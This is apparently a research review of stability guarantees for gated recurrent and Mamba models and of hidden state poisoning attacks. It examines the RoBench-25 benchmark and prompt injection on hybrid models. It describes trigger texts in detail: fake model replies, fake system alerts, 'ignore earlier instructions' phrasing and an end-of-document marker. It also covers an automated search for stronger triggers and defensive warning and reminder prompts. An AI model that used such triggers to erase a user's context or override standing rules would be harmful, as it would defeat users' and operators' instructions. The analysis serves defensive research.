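μ² c₁ Σ_j P_j^min (C̄_j B̄_j)² ≤ E‖y′ − y‖² ≤ c₂ M Σ_j P_j^max (C̄_j B̄_j)²

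P_j^min is the product of the smallest absolute eigenvalues of the first j − 1 transitions, P_j^max is the product of the largest, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Qi and colleagues conclude that a fixed model can't reduce its error below a minimum set by its parameters, which would explain why training on attacked examples helped such models so little. The same parameters also set a maximum error. They argue that input-dependent models don't have this minimum, but that their errors may explode.

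The lower bound is zero when μ = 0, for instance when a perturbation is as likely to push each value up as down. Its formula also multiplies by the eigenvalues when it should multiply by their squares, so it overstates the sum when the eigenvalues are below 1. In the upper bound, c₂ is constant only for a given sequence length, because it comes from a matrix that grows with the input. For an image read as 1,024 pixels, c₂ is about 425,000.

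For Mamba there is a bigger problem. Qi and colleagues apply the same matrix H to the clean and perturbed inputs, but in a selective model H depends on the input, and the error has two parts:

y′ − y = H(x′)(x′ − x) + [H(x′) − H(x)] x

The proof covers only the first term. It omits the second, which contains the effect of the changed gate and matters most for attacks on memory.

Their separate argument for an error explosion is mistaken. They infer that B̄_t becomes infinite as the step size approaches zero because its formula contains the inverse of Δ_t A. But the factor exp(Δ_t A) − I in the same formula shrinks as fast as the inverse grows, so the two cancel. For small steps, B̄_t is close to Δ_t B_t, which goes to zero. In the worked channel, a step size of 0.001 writes 0.1% of the input. A careless implementation could produce rounding errors when dividing two tiny numbers, but that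 would be a software fault.

The claim still has some support, since Qi and colleagues measured a more than fortyfold growth in the gap between clean and attacked signals across Mamba's state space layers after one kind of adversarial training. The middle term of the difference equation could produce such growth while the error stays finite. With A = −1 and the exact writing rule, each new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input, so it never exceeds the largest input seen so far, and two runs can't differ by more than twice that. An input-dependent model's error is therefore limited, but the limit depends on the size of the inputs and stored values, not on the weights alone. An error well below that limit can still erase everything the channel held.

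### Stability results for gated networks

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that the maximal Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer is never positive. The proof is short. The derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is exp(Δ_t A), so the derivative over a long text is the exponential of a sum. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens gives, for the state number that decays most slowly,

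λ_max = (its entry in A) × (its average step size)

The entry in A is negative and the step size is positive, so the product can't be above zero.

Halloran and colleagues wanted to know whether Mamba tolerates the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic, and the theorem is useful for that purpose. They also tested this tolerance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Switching from 32-bit numbers to the bfloat16 format changed the accuracy of Mamba models by 0.48 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for Pythia Transformers. With the other common 16-bit format, the changes were 0.10 and 0.13 points. These tests cover accidental errors, not errors chosen to do harm.

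The proof differentiates only with respect to the previous state and treats the gates as fixed. If an attacker changes a single token, the conclusion still holds within one layer, because the original and altered runs then read the same tokens and apply the same gates, which shrink the difference between them. But the initial difference includes [a(x′) − a(x)] h_{t−1}, which is part of a constant in the theorem's error term that grows with the stored state. If the attacker changes many tokens, each one adds a new such difference.

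An attack on memory would improve the stability score. With A = −1, a text of filler words at Δ = 0.01 has an exponent of −0.01, while a text made entirely of trigger tokens at Δ = 3 has an exponent of −3. By this measure, the model is far more stable while it reads the trigger tokens.

Control theorists have gone further with older gated networks and proved incremental stability. In *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020) derive inequalities on the weights of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, that are sufficient for input-to-state stability (ISS) and incremental ISS. An engineer can check whether a trained network satisfies these inequalities or impose them during training.

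These networks are harder to analyse than a Mamba layer in one respect, because their gates also depend on the previous state. A difference in the state changes the gate, which changes the next state, and a stability proof must rule out the difference growing through this loop. However, a GRU's new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in this range stays in it. This limits the troublesome factor h_{t−1}.

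*Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) gives a stability proof that accounts for changes in the gate, for a network with only a forget gate. The proof compares two runs with different inputs and starting states, and uses the sigmoid's maximum slope of ¼ to bound the difference between their forget gates.

The stability conditions are strict, so a network can fail them and still be stable. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) calls the GRU conditions conservative because they rely on worst-case norms of the weights, and describes an LSTM method that restricts weights and biases in a similarly conservative way.

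For one Mamba layer, the difference equation gives incremental stability with little extra work. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, so do the step sizes, and no retention factor exceeds some a_max below 1. The state is then bounded too, and the last two terms of the equation are at most K times the change in the input, for some number K. Summing over all steps, the gap due to changed inputs never exceeds

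K × (largest change in the input) / (1 − a_max)

When a_max = 0.999, dividing by 1 − a_max multiplies K by 1,000, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. The layer still qualifies as incrementally stable, as would one that forgets everything within five tokens.

### When the gates can jump

In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) analyse a continuous-time model of selective layers in which the gates may jump from one token to the next. They split the input into a selection signal, which sets the gates, and a driving input, which enters the state, although in Mamba both come from the same token. This separation lets them prove results that hold for every sequence of gate settings, including one an attacker picks.

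Zubić and Scaramuzza's first theorem concerns a system that loses energy at a guaranteed rate, where energy is a function that grows with the square of the state. With no driving input, the state shrinks exponentially whatever values the gates take. They call this the formal statement of forgetting.

A later theorem gives ISS. It requires the write strength to stay bounded and the energy to fall at a rate of at least 2δ under every admissible gate setting, for some positive δ. The result is

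‖h(t)‖ ≤ C e^{−γt} ‖h(0)‖ + σ(largest driving input so far)

where C and γ are positive constants and σ grows with the input. This is a real safety property, because no choice of gates can make the state explode. It limits the size of one state, however, and doesn't say how close two runs stay.

The condition also rules out any layer that could hold a fact indefinitely, because it requires every gate setting to make the state decay at a minimum rate δ. A Mamba layer preserves an old fact by keeping its step size near zero, so that the state barely changes. The closer to zero the step size can get, the smaller δ has to be.

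Zubić and Scaramuzza also prove a result they call irreversible forgetting. It applies if a single quadratic energy function shows, for every gate sequence, that the system never gives out more energy than it received. The number of state directions with zero energy under this function then can't fall over time, and no gate setting can make the output depend on the state along those directions. The result rests on a strong assumption that Zubić and Scaramuzza don't claim trained Mamba models satisfy, so it doesn't show that those models can be poisoned this way. A trigger also doesn't need this mechanism to make a model forget, since ordinary decay is enough.

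They then turned the theory into a training penalty. For each token, they tested a matrix inequality that holds when a single step of the Mamba recurrence can't create energy, and penalised violations. They tried this in a forecasting model that combines a Mamba branch with an attention branch, on seven datasets and four forecast lengths. The average violation fell by about 92%, from 0.0358 to 0.0029, with almost no change in accuracy, but the trained models have no certificate because some violations remained.

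Zubić and Scaramuzza also corrupted the inputs with noise, spikes, masked blocks, changed amplitudes or repeated values. The penalty again reduced violations, from 0.0235 to 0.0051, and made the states slightly smaller, but forecast error rose 126.76% above its clean level both with and without the penalty. They suggest that the rest of the network absorbs much of the effect, and they note that training included no corrupted inputs. Better stability inside the recurrence did not make the model's forecasts more robust, even to perturbations that nobody had optimised.

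### Two stable models, one of which remembers

Consider two recurrences:

h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + 0.5 x_t

h_t = 0.999 h_{t−1} + 0.001 x_t

Both are stable by every definition above. Suppose an access rule at the start of the prompt has set the state to 1.

| | Keeps 50% per token | Keeps 99.9% per token |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov exponent | −0.69 | −0.001 |
| Largest gap between runs if every input changes by up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
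| Tokens until a starting difference falls below 1% | 7 | 4,603 |
| Access rule left after ten tokens | 0.1% | 99% |

The first recurrence passes the stability tests by a wider margin because it forgets. The second recurrence's memory doesn't help it satisfy incremental ISS either. If two runs start with different prompts, only one of which contains the access rule, and then read the same web page, incremental ISS requires their states to converge. Once they have converged, the state no longer indicates whether the prompt contained the rule.

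A gated layer can behave like either of these recurrences, depending on its input. A stability proof has to cover both, and both count as stable, so the proof can't be used to detect an attack that moves the layer from the second to the first.

### What a certified radius covers

Certification methods for recurrent networks address deliberate attacks. The best-known one for LSTMs is *POPQORN* (Ko and colleagues, 2019). An LSTM multiplies gates by other nonlinear functions, which makes exact worst-case calculations impractical. *POPQORN* instead computes linear upper and lower bounds on each product, then combines them across time steps to find a radius around the input within which the classification can't change. The bounds cover every value the gates can take inside that radius, so the certificate accounts for changes in the gates.

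Such a certificate would protect a stored fact that the model's answer depended on, but only against small changes to the numbers that represent the input. That suits sensor readings or images. Replacing one word with another moves the vector at that position far, probably well outside any radius this kind of method could certify for a large model. An attacker who plants text in a web page usually adds tokens, and a longer input doesn't count as a small change to the original.

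### What a certificate of retention would state

Stability proofs set an upper limit on how much of a difference survives. To protect memory, a proof would have to set a lower limit. Take two texts that differ in one fact, and append the same string to both. In the first layer, apart from the small effect of the short convolution, both runs then use the same gates. The difference therefore decays by the same rule as any stored value, and for a state number whose entry in A is −λ, the surviving share is

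exp(−λ × (sum of the string's step sizes))

A certificate of retention would guarantee that this share is at least some number κ for every string of up to L tokens. If the step size can never exceed Δ_max, then κ = exp(−λ L Δ_max). With λ = 1 and Δ_max = 0.01, the guaranteed share is about 61% after 50 tokens and 0.7% after 500. With Δ_max = 0.1, it is 0.7% after only 50 tokens. Softplus sets no maximum, so a certificate for an ordinary Mamba layer would require finding the largest step size that real token strings can produce. That looks feasible in the first layer and much harder in deeper ones, where the step size also depends on context.

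A guarantee about the state would still be incomplete, because the model may be unable to use a fact that has survived there. An operator needs a guarantee about the model's behaviour, namely that after any string of up to L tokens, it still correctly answers a question about the protected fact, by a stated margin. The guarantee would also have to specify which facts are protected, because a state of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ earlier texts, so no model of this kind can be guaranteed to keep everything.

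Retention and stability can coexist if the retention guarantee covers only a limited number of tokens, L. The difference between two runs must stay above κ times its starting value for those L tokens, but can fade to zero afterward. For half of the difference to survive any 1,000 tokens, even if an attacker chooses them all, the average loss per token can be at most 0.07%.

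## Prompt attacks on purely recurrent language models

Nearly all the direct evidence on how short triggers affect purely recurrent language models comes from RoBench-25, a benchmark that Le Mercier and colleagues built to test whether a model can still answer questions about a text after a hidden state poisoning attack (HiSPA). In their latest results, five of seven plain-language triggers lower Mamba's accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. The loss is probably real, but Mamba was already weak at the task, and the experiment can't distinguish an erased memory from other ways a fake message might mislead a model.

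### How RoBench-25 works

The benchmark has 240 true-or-false questions, two for each of 120 abstracts of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. In each pair, one answer is true and the other is false. GPT-5 wrote the questions, a person checked them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them again. The questions cover details that a reader could hardly guess without seeing the abstract.

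Each prompt begins with the target abstract, followed by the trigger, six unrelated abstracts and the first question. The model gets the second question after answering the first. Abstracts average 261 tokens, so nearly 1,600 tokens separate the trigger from the first question. Le Mercier and colleagues also wrote two defensive instructions, a warning placed before the target abstract and a reminder placed after the unrelated ones. They tested four prompt layouts: no instruction, the warning alone, the reminder alone, and both.

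The seven triggers are short messages in ordinary English. One tells the model to ignore earlier instructions. Another imitates a system alert that labels the preceding text as spam. The other five contain a fake reply from the model, which typically claims that the earlier text is gone or must be removed.

Le Mercier and colleagues report results as a clipped Heidke skill score (CHSS), which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. For true/false questions the formula is

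CHSS = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

A CHSS of 0.2 therefore means 60% accuracy. Percentage changes in CHSS can look large when the scores are low. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 is a 50% drop, but accuracy falls only from 60% to 55%.

The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, a Transformer of the same size. Both were trained on the Pile, a text collection released in 2020, so their training data cannot have included the abstracts. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

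### What happened to Mamba

Without defensive instructions, Mamba's CHSS falls from 0.242 to an average of about 0.09 across the seven triggers, and its accuracy falls from 62% to about 55%. The table averages Mamba's results over all four layouts. Le Mercier and colleagues tested Mamba-2 only with the reminder.

| Trigger | Mamba, correct answers | Mamba-2, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 55.8% |
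| Plain instruction to ignore earlier instructions | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Fake answer calling the text spam, then a fake user's order to forget | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| Fake answer saying that it must forget | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Fake system notice of memory loss, then a fake error message as the answer | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| Fake answer denying any memory | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Fake answer saying that the text is dangerous and must be erased | 54.5% | 53.8% |
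| Fake system alert calling the text spam | 59.7% | 63.3% |

With 62% of 240 questions correct, the standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 240) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 56% to 68%, which in CHSS is 0.12 to 0.36. If the clean and attacked runs were independent, the difference between them would have a margin of about 9 points either way, and most of the drops in the table would not stand out.

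The clean and triggered conditions use the same questions, so their results aren't independent. Le Mercier and colleagues compared each trigger with the clean condition abstract by abstract, which removes much of the noise, and corrected for having tested seven triggers. The five triggers that contain a fake answer still caused significant drops, each with p below 0.0001. The other two, the plain instruction and the spam alert, lowered Mamba's score by less than 2 points each, and neither effect was significant.

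Their other test, of whether Mamba's clean score is better than guessing, is less careful. It gives p = 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ by counting 960 answers, but these come from the same 240 questions asked in four layouts. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, warn that benchmarks often misstate their uncertainty by treating related prompts as independent. With 240 answers, p is about 0.0004, and if the two questions on each abstract count as one, it is about 0.01. So Mamba probably does retrieve some information from the abstracts, but not much.

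The scores also vary considerably between runs. In a later search for stronger triggers, which also used the reminder without the warning, Mamba got 59.2% right with no trigger, compared with 63.8% in the main experiment. With the plain instruction to ignore earlier text, it got 56.3% right in the search and 60.8% in the main experiment. These differences are nearly as large as some of the effects that Le Mercier and colleagues report, so the ranking of individual triggers may not be reliable.

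### Two Transformers that could hardly fall

Without defensive instructions, Pythia's clean CHSS is 0.033, or 51.7% correct, which is close to guessing. This score is based on 480 answers. A model that guessed on all of them would score about 0.02 on average, rather than zero, because CHSS sets below-chance results to zero.

Le Mercier and colleagues say that the triggers improve Pythia's score by 41%, but the scores in their table give about 59%. Neither figure means much, because accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 52.6%. Pythia's score had almost no room to fall, so the fact that it didn't is weak evidence that Transformers resist these triggers.

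To address this objection, Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3-3B, an instruction-tuned Transformer. It answered every question correctly without a trigger. With triggers, its CHSS averaged 0.998 and never fell below 0.983 for any combination of trigger and layout. They argue that if a Transformer is unaffected whether its accuracy without triggers is near the floor or at the ceiling, Mamba's losses must come from its architecture.

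This doesn't follow, because a model with a near-perfect score can become much less sure of the right answers without its score changing. The models always give their most probable answer, so if a trigger cut SmolLM3's probability for the right answer from 99.9% to 80%, it would still score 100%. Mamba scored about 62% without a trigger, and at that level a small drop in the right answer's probability is enough to flip some answers. SmolLM3 was also trained on different data from Mamba and had instruction training. A fairer test would use a Transformer that gets perhaps 60% to 80% right without a trigger, or a recurrent model that gets nearly everything right.

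### The correction

Le Mercier and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2026. The March 2026 version reported that the fake spam alert reduced Mamba's CHSS to exactly zero in every layout. The latest version attributes these zeros to a fault in the scoring code.

The scoring program extracted each answer by removing as many characters from the start of the output as the prompt contained. With this trigger, converting the text to tokens and back shortened it by one character, so the program also removed the first letter of the answer. It marked all 960 of Mamba's replies wrong because "True" and "False" had become "rue" and "alse". When scored correctly, Mamba gets 59.7% of the answers right with the trigger and 61.5% without it.

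The old result should have looked suspicious, because a model that retained nothing from the abstract would still get about half the true/false answers right by guessing. Getting every answer wrong requires either a bug or a model that knows every answer and gives the opposite. CHSS hid the problem because it converts every accuracy from 0% to 50% to zero. Users of the benchmark should report raw accuracy alongside the score.

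Le Mercier and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis with further tests. Three Transformers lost the same first letter under this trigger. Mamba also lost it when the alert asked it to consider the text instead of ignoring it, and even when the alert was just the word "chicken". The fault had also distorted the results of their automated search for stronger triggers. Of the 146 triggers tried on Mamba, 38 scored near zero for this reason alone, and the researchers excluded those from their analysis.

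The headline figure also changed. The March version reported a 71% average drop in Mamba's CHSS with the reminder in place, but this is hard to reproduce from its table, which gives 54% with the reminder and 73% without it. The latest version reports a 62% drop without either defensive instruction, so the two headline figures aren't comparable. In the three layouts that include a defensive instruction, the corrected drop is 37% to 43%, so the new headline figure comes from the layout in which Mamba did worst.

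The scoring fault may also explain another reported collapse. A trigger search that used Mamba's internal state produced a string containing the end-of-document marker, and the paper's latest version still reports that this string reduces Mamba to guessing. But its appendix lists that marker, used alone, among the inputs that the fault affected. The faulty code deleted special markers from the output before cutting off the prompt, so the cut would also have removed the start of the answer. If the longer string was scored with the same code, its score isn't evidence of forgetting.

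### Do warnings and reminders help?

The warning tells the model to disregard any later instruction to forget or ignore the text. The reminder gives the target abstract's title and asks the model to remember its contents. The table shows Mamba's accuracy in each layout but omits the spam alert because of the scoring fault.

| Defensive instructions | No trigger | Average of the other six triggers | Drop in points |
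|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.1% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| Reminder only | 63.8% | 57.4% | 6.4 |
| Warning only | 59.6% | 55.9% | 3.7 |
| Both | 60.4% | 55.4% | 5.0 |

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the reminder helps and the warning is harmful. They suggest that the warning adds noise, since longer prompts tend to lower accuracy. This matches the scores without a trigger, although a difference of 2 or 3 points is within the sampling error. Under attack, however, Mamba did slightly better with the warning alone than with no defence. The reminder gave the best accuracy in both columns.

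A reminder can't restore information that the hidden state has lost, but it could help the model use what remains or connect the title in the question with the abstract. So if the 3.6-point gain under attack is real, the triggers had not completely erased the abstract. The gain has little practical value for an operator, because an attacked Mamba with a reminder still gets more than 40% of true/false questions wrong.

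### Mamba-2

Mamba-2's CHSS rises from 0.117 without a trigger to an average of 0.133 across the seven triggers, or from 55.8% to 56.7% correct. Four triggers lower the score and three raise it, and the spam alert raises it most. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish an attack. With 240 questions, even the score without a trigger isn't clearly better than guessing (p is about 0.07).

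They then looked for triggers aimed at Mamba-2 specifically. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, proposed a trigger, received Mamba-2's benchmark score, and used it to propose the next. Of 95 triggers, 37 reduced CHSS to zero. The successful ones start with a label introducing an answer, and most follow it with an instruction to ignore what came before.

Small changes to the attack's format consistently affected accuracy. Mamba-2's accuracy was 59.6% when an instruction to ignore earlier text had no label, 57.9% when it was labelled as a user's message, and 52.5% when it was labelled as an answer. Removing the line break before the answer label lowered accuracy to 50% or below. Le Mercier and colleagues think this makes the fake answer look more like text the model has just written.

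The content of the fake answer mattered much less. CHSS fell to zero after a polite refusal or a single word saying the task was finished, and to 0.017 after a remark about the weather, though none of these contained an instruction to forget anything.

Le Mercier and colleagues describe this as a total collapse, but the model's accuracy starts at only 55.8%, so it can't fall much before it reaches the level of guessing. The lowest accuracies they report are around 46%, which is within sampling error of guessing. The search also chose and scored its triggers on the same questions, so some of the effect is probably luck, and a fresh set of abstracts would give a fairer estimate. The format pattern is still hard to explain as noise, because so many variants have effects in the same direction, so Mamba-2 does seem to be sensitive to fake answers.

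### Erasure, obedience or confusion?

Le Mercier and colleagues think that the triggers work by overwriting the hidden state. There are at least two rival explanations. Mamba might follow the trigger as an instruction to forget, or any strange text in the middle of a prompt might disrupt a weak base model.

The results for additional triggers make it unlikely that the attack works simply by confusing the model. The search on Mamba included several harmless interruptions, such as greetings and sentences about a lighthouse or an orchestra. With six of these, accuracy averaged 58.4%, only slightly below the 59.2% with no trigger.

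Obedience to the instruction to forget is harder to rule out. Le Mercier and colleagues argue against it by comparing one pair of fake answers. Mamba loses 7.5 points when the fake answer says that the text is unsafe and permanently deleted, and still loses 5.4 when it says that the text is safe and permanently kept. They infer that the fake-answer format causes most of the drop and that the instruction to forget adds little.

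Their full list of results, however, contains eight pairs of fake answers. In each pair, one version claims to forget or discard earlier material and the other claims to keep or follow it.

| What Mamba read after the abstract | Average correct answers |
|---|---|
| No trigger | 59.2% |
| Fake answers claiming to keep or follow earlier material | 57.2% |
| Fake answers claiming to forget or discard it | 54.7% |

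The forgetting version scored lower in seven of the eight pairs. On average, the format lowers the score by about 2 points and the claim of forgetting lowers it by another 2.5, so the meaning of the words matters at least as much as the format. The pair that Le Mercier and colleagues chose is unusual, and it includes the lowest score among the 108 triggers left after the exclusions. The lowest of that many noisy scores will usually exaggerate the true effect.

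These results do not show that Mamba was following an instruction. It has not been trained to follow instructions, and the plain instruction to ignore earlier text had little effect in the main experiment. But a base model is trained to continue a document plausibly, and a wrong answer becomes more plausible after someone in the document says that they remember nothing. This could lower accuracy without erasing anything, and it could also happen in a Transformer.

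Erasure is a reasonable explanation for why fake answers work better than plain instructions. A reply usually marks the end of an exchange, and selective models may clear their state at such boundaries. But RoBench-25 records only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the step sizes rose during the trigger or whether the abstract had disappeared from the state.

Low accuracy could also come from a preference for one answer. Since every abstract has one true and one false question, a model that always outputs "True" has exactly 50% accuracy and a CHSS of zero, even if its hidden state still encodes the abstract. Counting how often the model gives each answer would be an easy way to check for this.

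It would help a lot to run the benchmark without the target abstract. Mamba gets about 55% right after the triggers. If it also gets 55% without ever seeing the abstract, the triggers may have erased everything it retained from the abstract. If it gets 50%, some of that information survived.

The second experiment would test the gates directly. A researcher could leave the trigger in the prompt but set the retention factors to 1 while the model reads it, so that the old state doesn't decay but the trigger's words still enter the state as usual. Accuracy should recover if decay causes the damage and stay low if the words mislead the model. Ye and colleagues have shown that Mamba's step sizes can be overridden for chosen tokens without retraining, so this experiment shouldn't be difficult to build.

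### Other groups and stronger models

There appears to be no independent replication of the RoBench-25 results. *CLASP* (2026), a follow-up on detecting HiSPAs, comes from the same group. The closest independent work, *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025), predates the benchmark and addresses a different question. It compares Mamba models with Transformers on four prompt attacks from a public vulnerability scanner.

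One attack is meant to make the model output raw control codes, which can disrupt a terminal. Another is a request to repeat a word forever, which sometimes makes a model produce other data instead. A third hides an instruction inside a translation task, and the last is a request for code that relies on nonexistent software packages. Llewellyn and colleagues ran every prompt 25 times on each of nine models. Their statistical method groups similar prompts so that versions of the same prompt don't count as separate evidence.

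The results were mixed. Mamba models seemed somewhat more vulnerable than Transformers to the control-code attack, including when Falcon-Mamba-7B was compared with Falcon-7B, a Transformer trained on the same data. The repetition attack worked better on most of the Transformers. Transformers generally did better on the translation and software-package attacks, though one of them was an exception. Llewellyn and colleagues note that several differences became less certain once they accounted for variation in the models' outputs.

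So there is no general rule that Mamba models are easier to attack with prompts. This doesn't contradict Le Mercier and colleagues, because none of the four attacks tests whether a model has forgotten earlier text. The translation attack comes closest, since it tells the model to ignore its instructions, but it succeeds when the model prints the attacker's words, which a model could do without having forgotten the earlier text.

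The biggest gap is the lack of a test on a capable, purely recurrent model. Le Mercier and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no open instruction-tuned Mamba of comparable size exists. There is at least one candidate, Haven's *Mamba-Chat*, a version of Mamba-2.8B fine-tuned on 16,000 conversations and published in December 2023. This is fairly light training, and the model may still be poor at retrieval. But it has the same size and architecture as the model in the main experiment, so testing it would show whether some chat training changes the result.

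Tests of larger models would be more informative. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) presents Falcon-Mamba-7B as the first competitive 7-billion-parameter language model without attention. In Llewellyn and colleagues' comparison of nine models, it was the best at mathematics and about average at resisting most of the attacks. There seem to be no published HiSPA tests of Falcon-Mamba-7B, or of RWKV and xLSTM, two other families of recurrent language models. A drop in one of these models from nearly 100% accuracy without a trigger towards 50% with one would be much stronger evidence than a 7-point loss in a model that was already getting almost 40% of the questions wrong.

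## Attacks on hybrid models and the link to prompt injection

Most deployed models with gated recurrence are hybrids, and their attention layers may recover what a trigger removes from the hidden state. Le Mercier and colleagues tested two hybrids, Jamba-1.7-Mini and Nemotron-3-Nano, and both still answered questions about the target abstract correctly under nearly every plain-language trigger. The researchers nevertheless conclude that hybrids are vulnerable, mainly because similar text made prompt injection more successful against Jamba. That increase is probably real, but their comparison can't show that the recurrent layers caused it.

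### What attention layers can recover

A trigger can't change the keys and values that attention layers have already stored for earlier text. Even if it clears the state of every recurrent layer after the model has read an abstract, a question that names the abstract's method can still produce a query close to the stored keys. A single attention layer may then be enough to retrieve the answer.

The trigger can interfere with the query, however. An attention layer computes its queries from the output of the layers below, and in Jamba seven-eighths of those are Mamba layers, whose state the trigger has emptied. The question's words come after the trigger, so it doesn't erase them, and a query built mostly from them should still work. A question such as "what did the other paper find?" depends more on earlier context and is more likely to fail.

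The number of attention layers also matters because some questions take several lookups. Suppose one sentence assigns Anna to a project and another marks that project as confidential. To answer whether Anna's project is confidential, the model has to find the project first and then its status. The second lookup needs an attention layer above the one that did the first, so a model with few attention layers can chain fewer lookups without help from its recurrent layers.

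Standing rules may be the hardest case for hybrid models. When someone asks an agent to send out a customer record, the request doesn't mention the rule against doing so. The model can apply the rule only if an attention layer retrieves it without that cue or a recurrent layer has kept it in its state. RoBench-25 can't show how hybrids handle this, because its questions name the method they are about, which makes retrieval by attention as easy as possible.

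### Jamba and the end-of-document marker

Le Mercier and colleagues tested Jamba-1.7-Mini, an instruction-tuned model with 52 billion parameters, without a trigger and with each of the seven plain-language triggers, in all four prompt layouts. Its CHSS was always 1.000 or 0.992, so it never got more than one of the 240 questions wrong.

They take this as confirmation that the hybrid design makes Jamba resilient, but the test may also have been too easy. The prompts were around 2,000 tokens long, while Jamba models handle up to 256,000 tokens without losing accuracy on RULER, the long-text retrieval benchmark. Jamba's confidence in its answers could have dropped sharply without changing its score, as happened with SmolLM3. RoBench-25 can put all 120 abstracts into one prompt of about 32,000 tokens, which might lower Jamba's score enough for a trigger's effect to be visible.

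A more direct test would block the attention layers from attending to the target abstract. If Jamba then did well without a trigger but badly with one, the trigger must have damaged the recurrent memory, and attention must have been making up for the damage. If Jamba did badly in both cases, the recurrent layers never held the answers for a trigger to erase.

One trigger, the optimised string with an end-of-document marker, did reduce Jamba's CHSS to zero. The same trigger reportedly reduced Mamba to guessing. Pythia's CHSS also fell to zero, but three instruction-tuned Transformers, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and SmolLM3, resisted the trigger.

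Pythia has no recurrent gates, so this result can't be evidence that gating caused Jamba's collapse. Pythia's drop is not very informative, because its score was already close to zero without a trigger. Still, a Transformer might react to the marker because developers often pack unrelated documents into one training sequence with a marker between them, and any model trained this way can learn that text before the marker is irrelevant to what follows. Le Mercier and colleagues also think the trigger exploits a broader weakness, and they leave special markers out of their later analysis.

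The collapse may not be real, because the original scoring code's fault with special markers could also have cut off the start of Jamba's answers, though the description of the fault doesn't mention Jamba.

The fault only occurs if a model's tokenizer, the component that converts text to tokens, treats the string as a special marker. Mamba and Pythia share a tokenizer that does, and Jamba's seems to reserve the same string. The Llama 3 models and SmolLM3 spell their markers differently, so they process the string as ordinary text. The fault would therefore affect the three models that collapsed but not the three that resisted. The results would split the same way if the models were genuinely reacting to the marker. On either explanation, the tokenizer predicts the result better than the architecture does.

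Raw accuracy would distinguish a genuine loss from the scoring fault, since it would be near 50% in the first case and near zero in the second. If the effect is genuine, an operator can probably block it by making the tokenizer treat the marker's spelling as ordinary text in untrusted input.

### Nemotron's one low score

Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, so about 21% of these layers are attention, compared with 12.5% in Jamba. Le Mercier and colleagues tested it only with the reminder in place. They also restricted its output to "True" or "False", which stopped it from reasoning before it answered.

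| Trigger | Nemotron-3-Nano, correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Plain instruction to ignore earlier instructions | 95.0% |
| Fake answer calling the text spam, then a fake user's order to forget | 100% |
| Fake answer saying that it must forget | 96.7% |
| Fake system notice of memory loss, then a fake error message as the answer | 100% |
| Fake answer denying any memory | 98.8% |
| Fake answer saying that the text is dangerous and must be erased | 99.6% |
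| Fake system alert calling the text spam | 84.2% |
| End-of-document marker | 97.9% |

The spam alert is the trigger that produced Mamba's false zeros, so Nemotron's low score under it needs checking. The latest version of the paper corrects the scoring fault and still gives Nemotron the same score. The fault made all of Mamba's answers count as wrong, so it can't have affected Nemotron in the same way, because Nemotron scored 84.2%. Le Mercier and colleagues suspect that the fault partly affected two other triggers in their search on Mamba, but accuracy under those triggers was only 8% and 12%.

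The drop is also too large to explain easily by chance. Nemotron got 25 more questions wrong with the alert than without a trigger. This difference of 10.4 points is nearly four standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent.

It's less clear that the alert erased anything. An instruction-tuned model might simply follow an instruction to ignore the text above when it looks like a system alert. Mamba-2, which has the same kind of recurrent layer and no attention, did better with this alert than without it. The other triggers raised Nemotron's accuracy, two of them to 100%, although most are worded as if the text were gone or must be forgotten. So the wording before the question seems to affect whether Nemotron answers "True" or "False", independently of what it retains from the text.

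Nobody designed these triggers for Nemotron. A targeted search found much stronger ones for Mamba-2, and Le Mercier and colleagues leave a similar search on Nemotron for future work. Nemotron's good scores therefore show only that it resists a few generic messages, and an attacker with the weights could search for stronger triggers.

### Does a distractor help prompt injection?

An attacker who wants a model to follow planted instructions might first try to make it forget the user's. Le Mercier and colleagues tested this with three of the seven datasets in Open-Prompt-Injections, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in 2024. The benchmark gives a model a task and some data that contains an instruction to do a different task. The three datasets cover sentiment analysis, spam detection and duplicate sentences.

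The benchmark's attack success value measures how well the model performs the attacker's task, so higher values are worse for the user. The table gives the value's average and standard deviation for each type of distractor, the text just before the planted instruction.

| Distractor | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 ± 0.117 | 0.403 ± 0.117 | 0.272 ± 0.179 |
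| Escape characters, such as line breaks | 0.565 ± 0.089 | 0.467 ± 0.113 | 0.388 ± 0.169 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.612 ± 0.122 | 0.498 ± 0.062 | 0.142 ± 0.154 |
| Fake answer to the user's task | 0.713 ± 0.160 | 0.380 ± 0.096 | 0.398 ± 0.142 |
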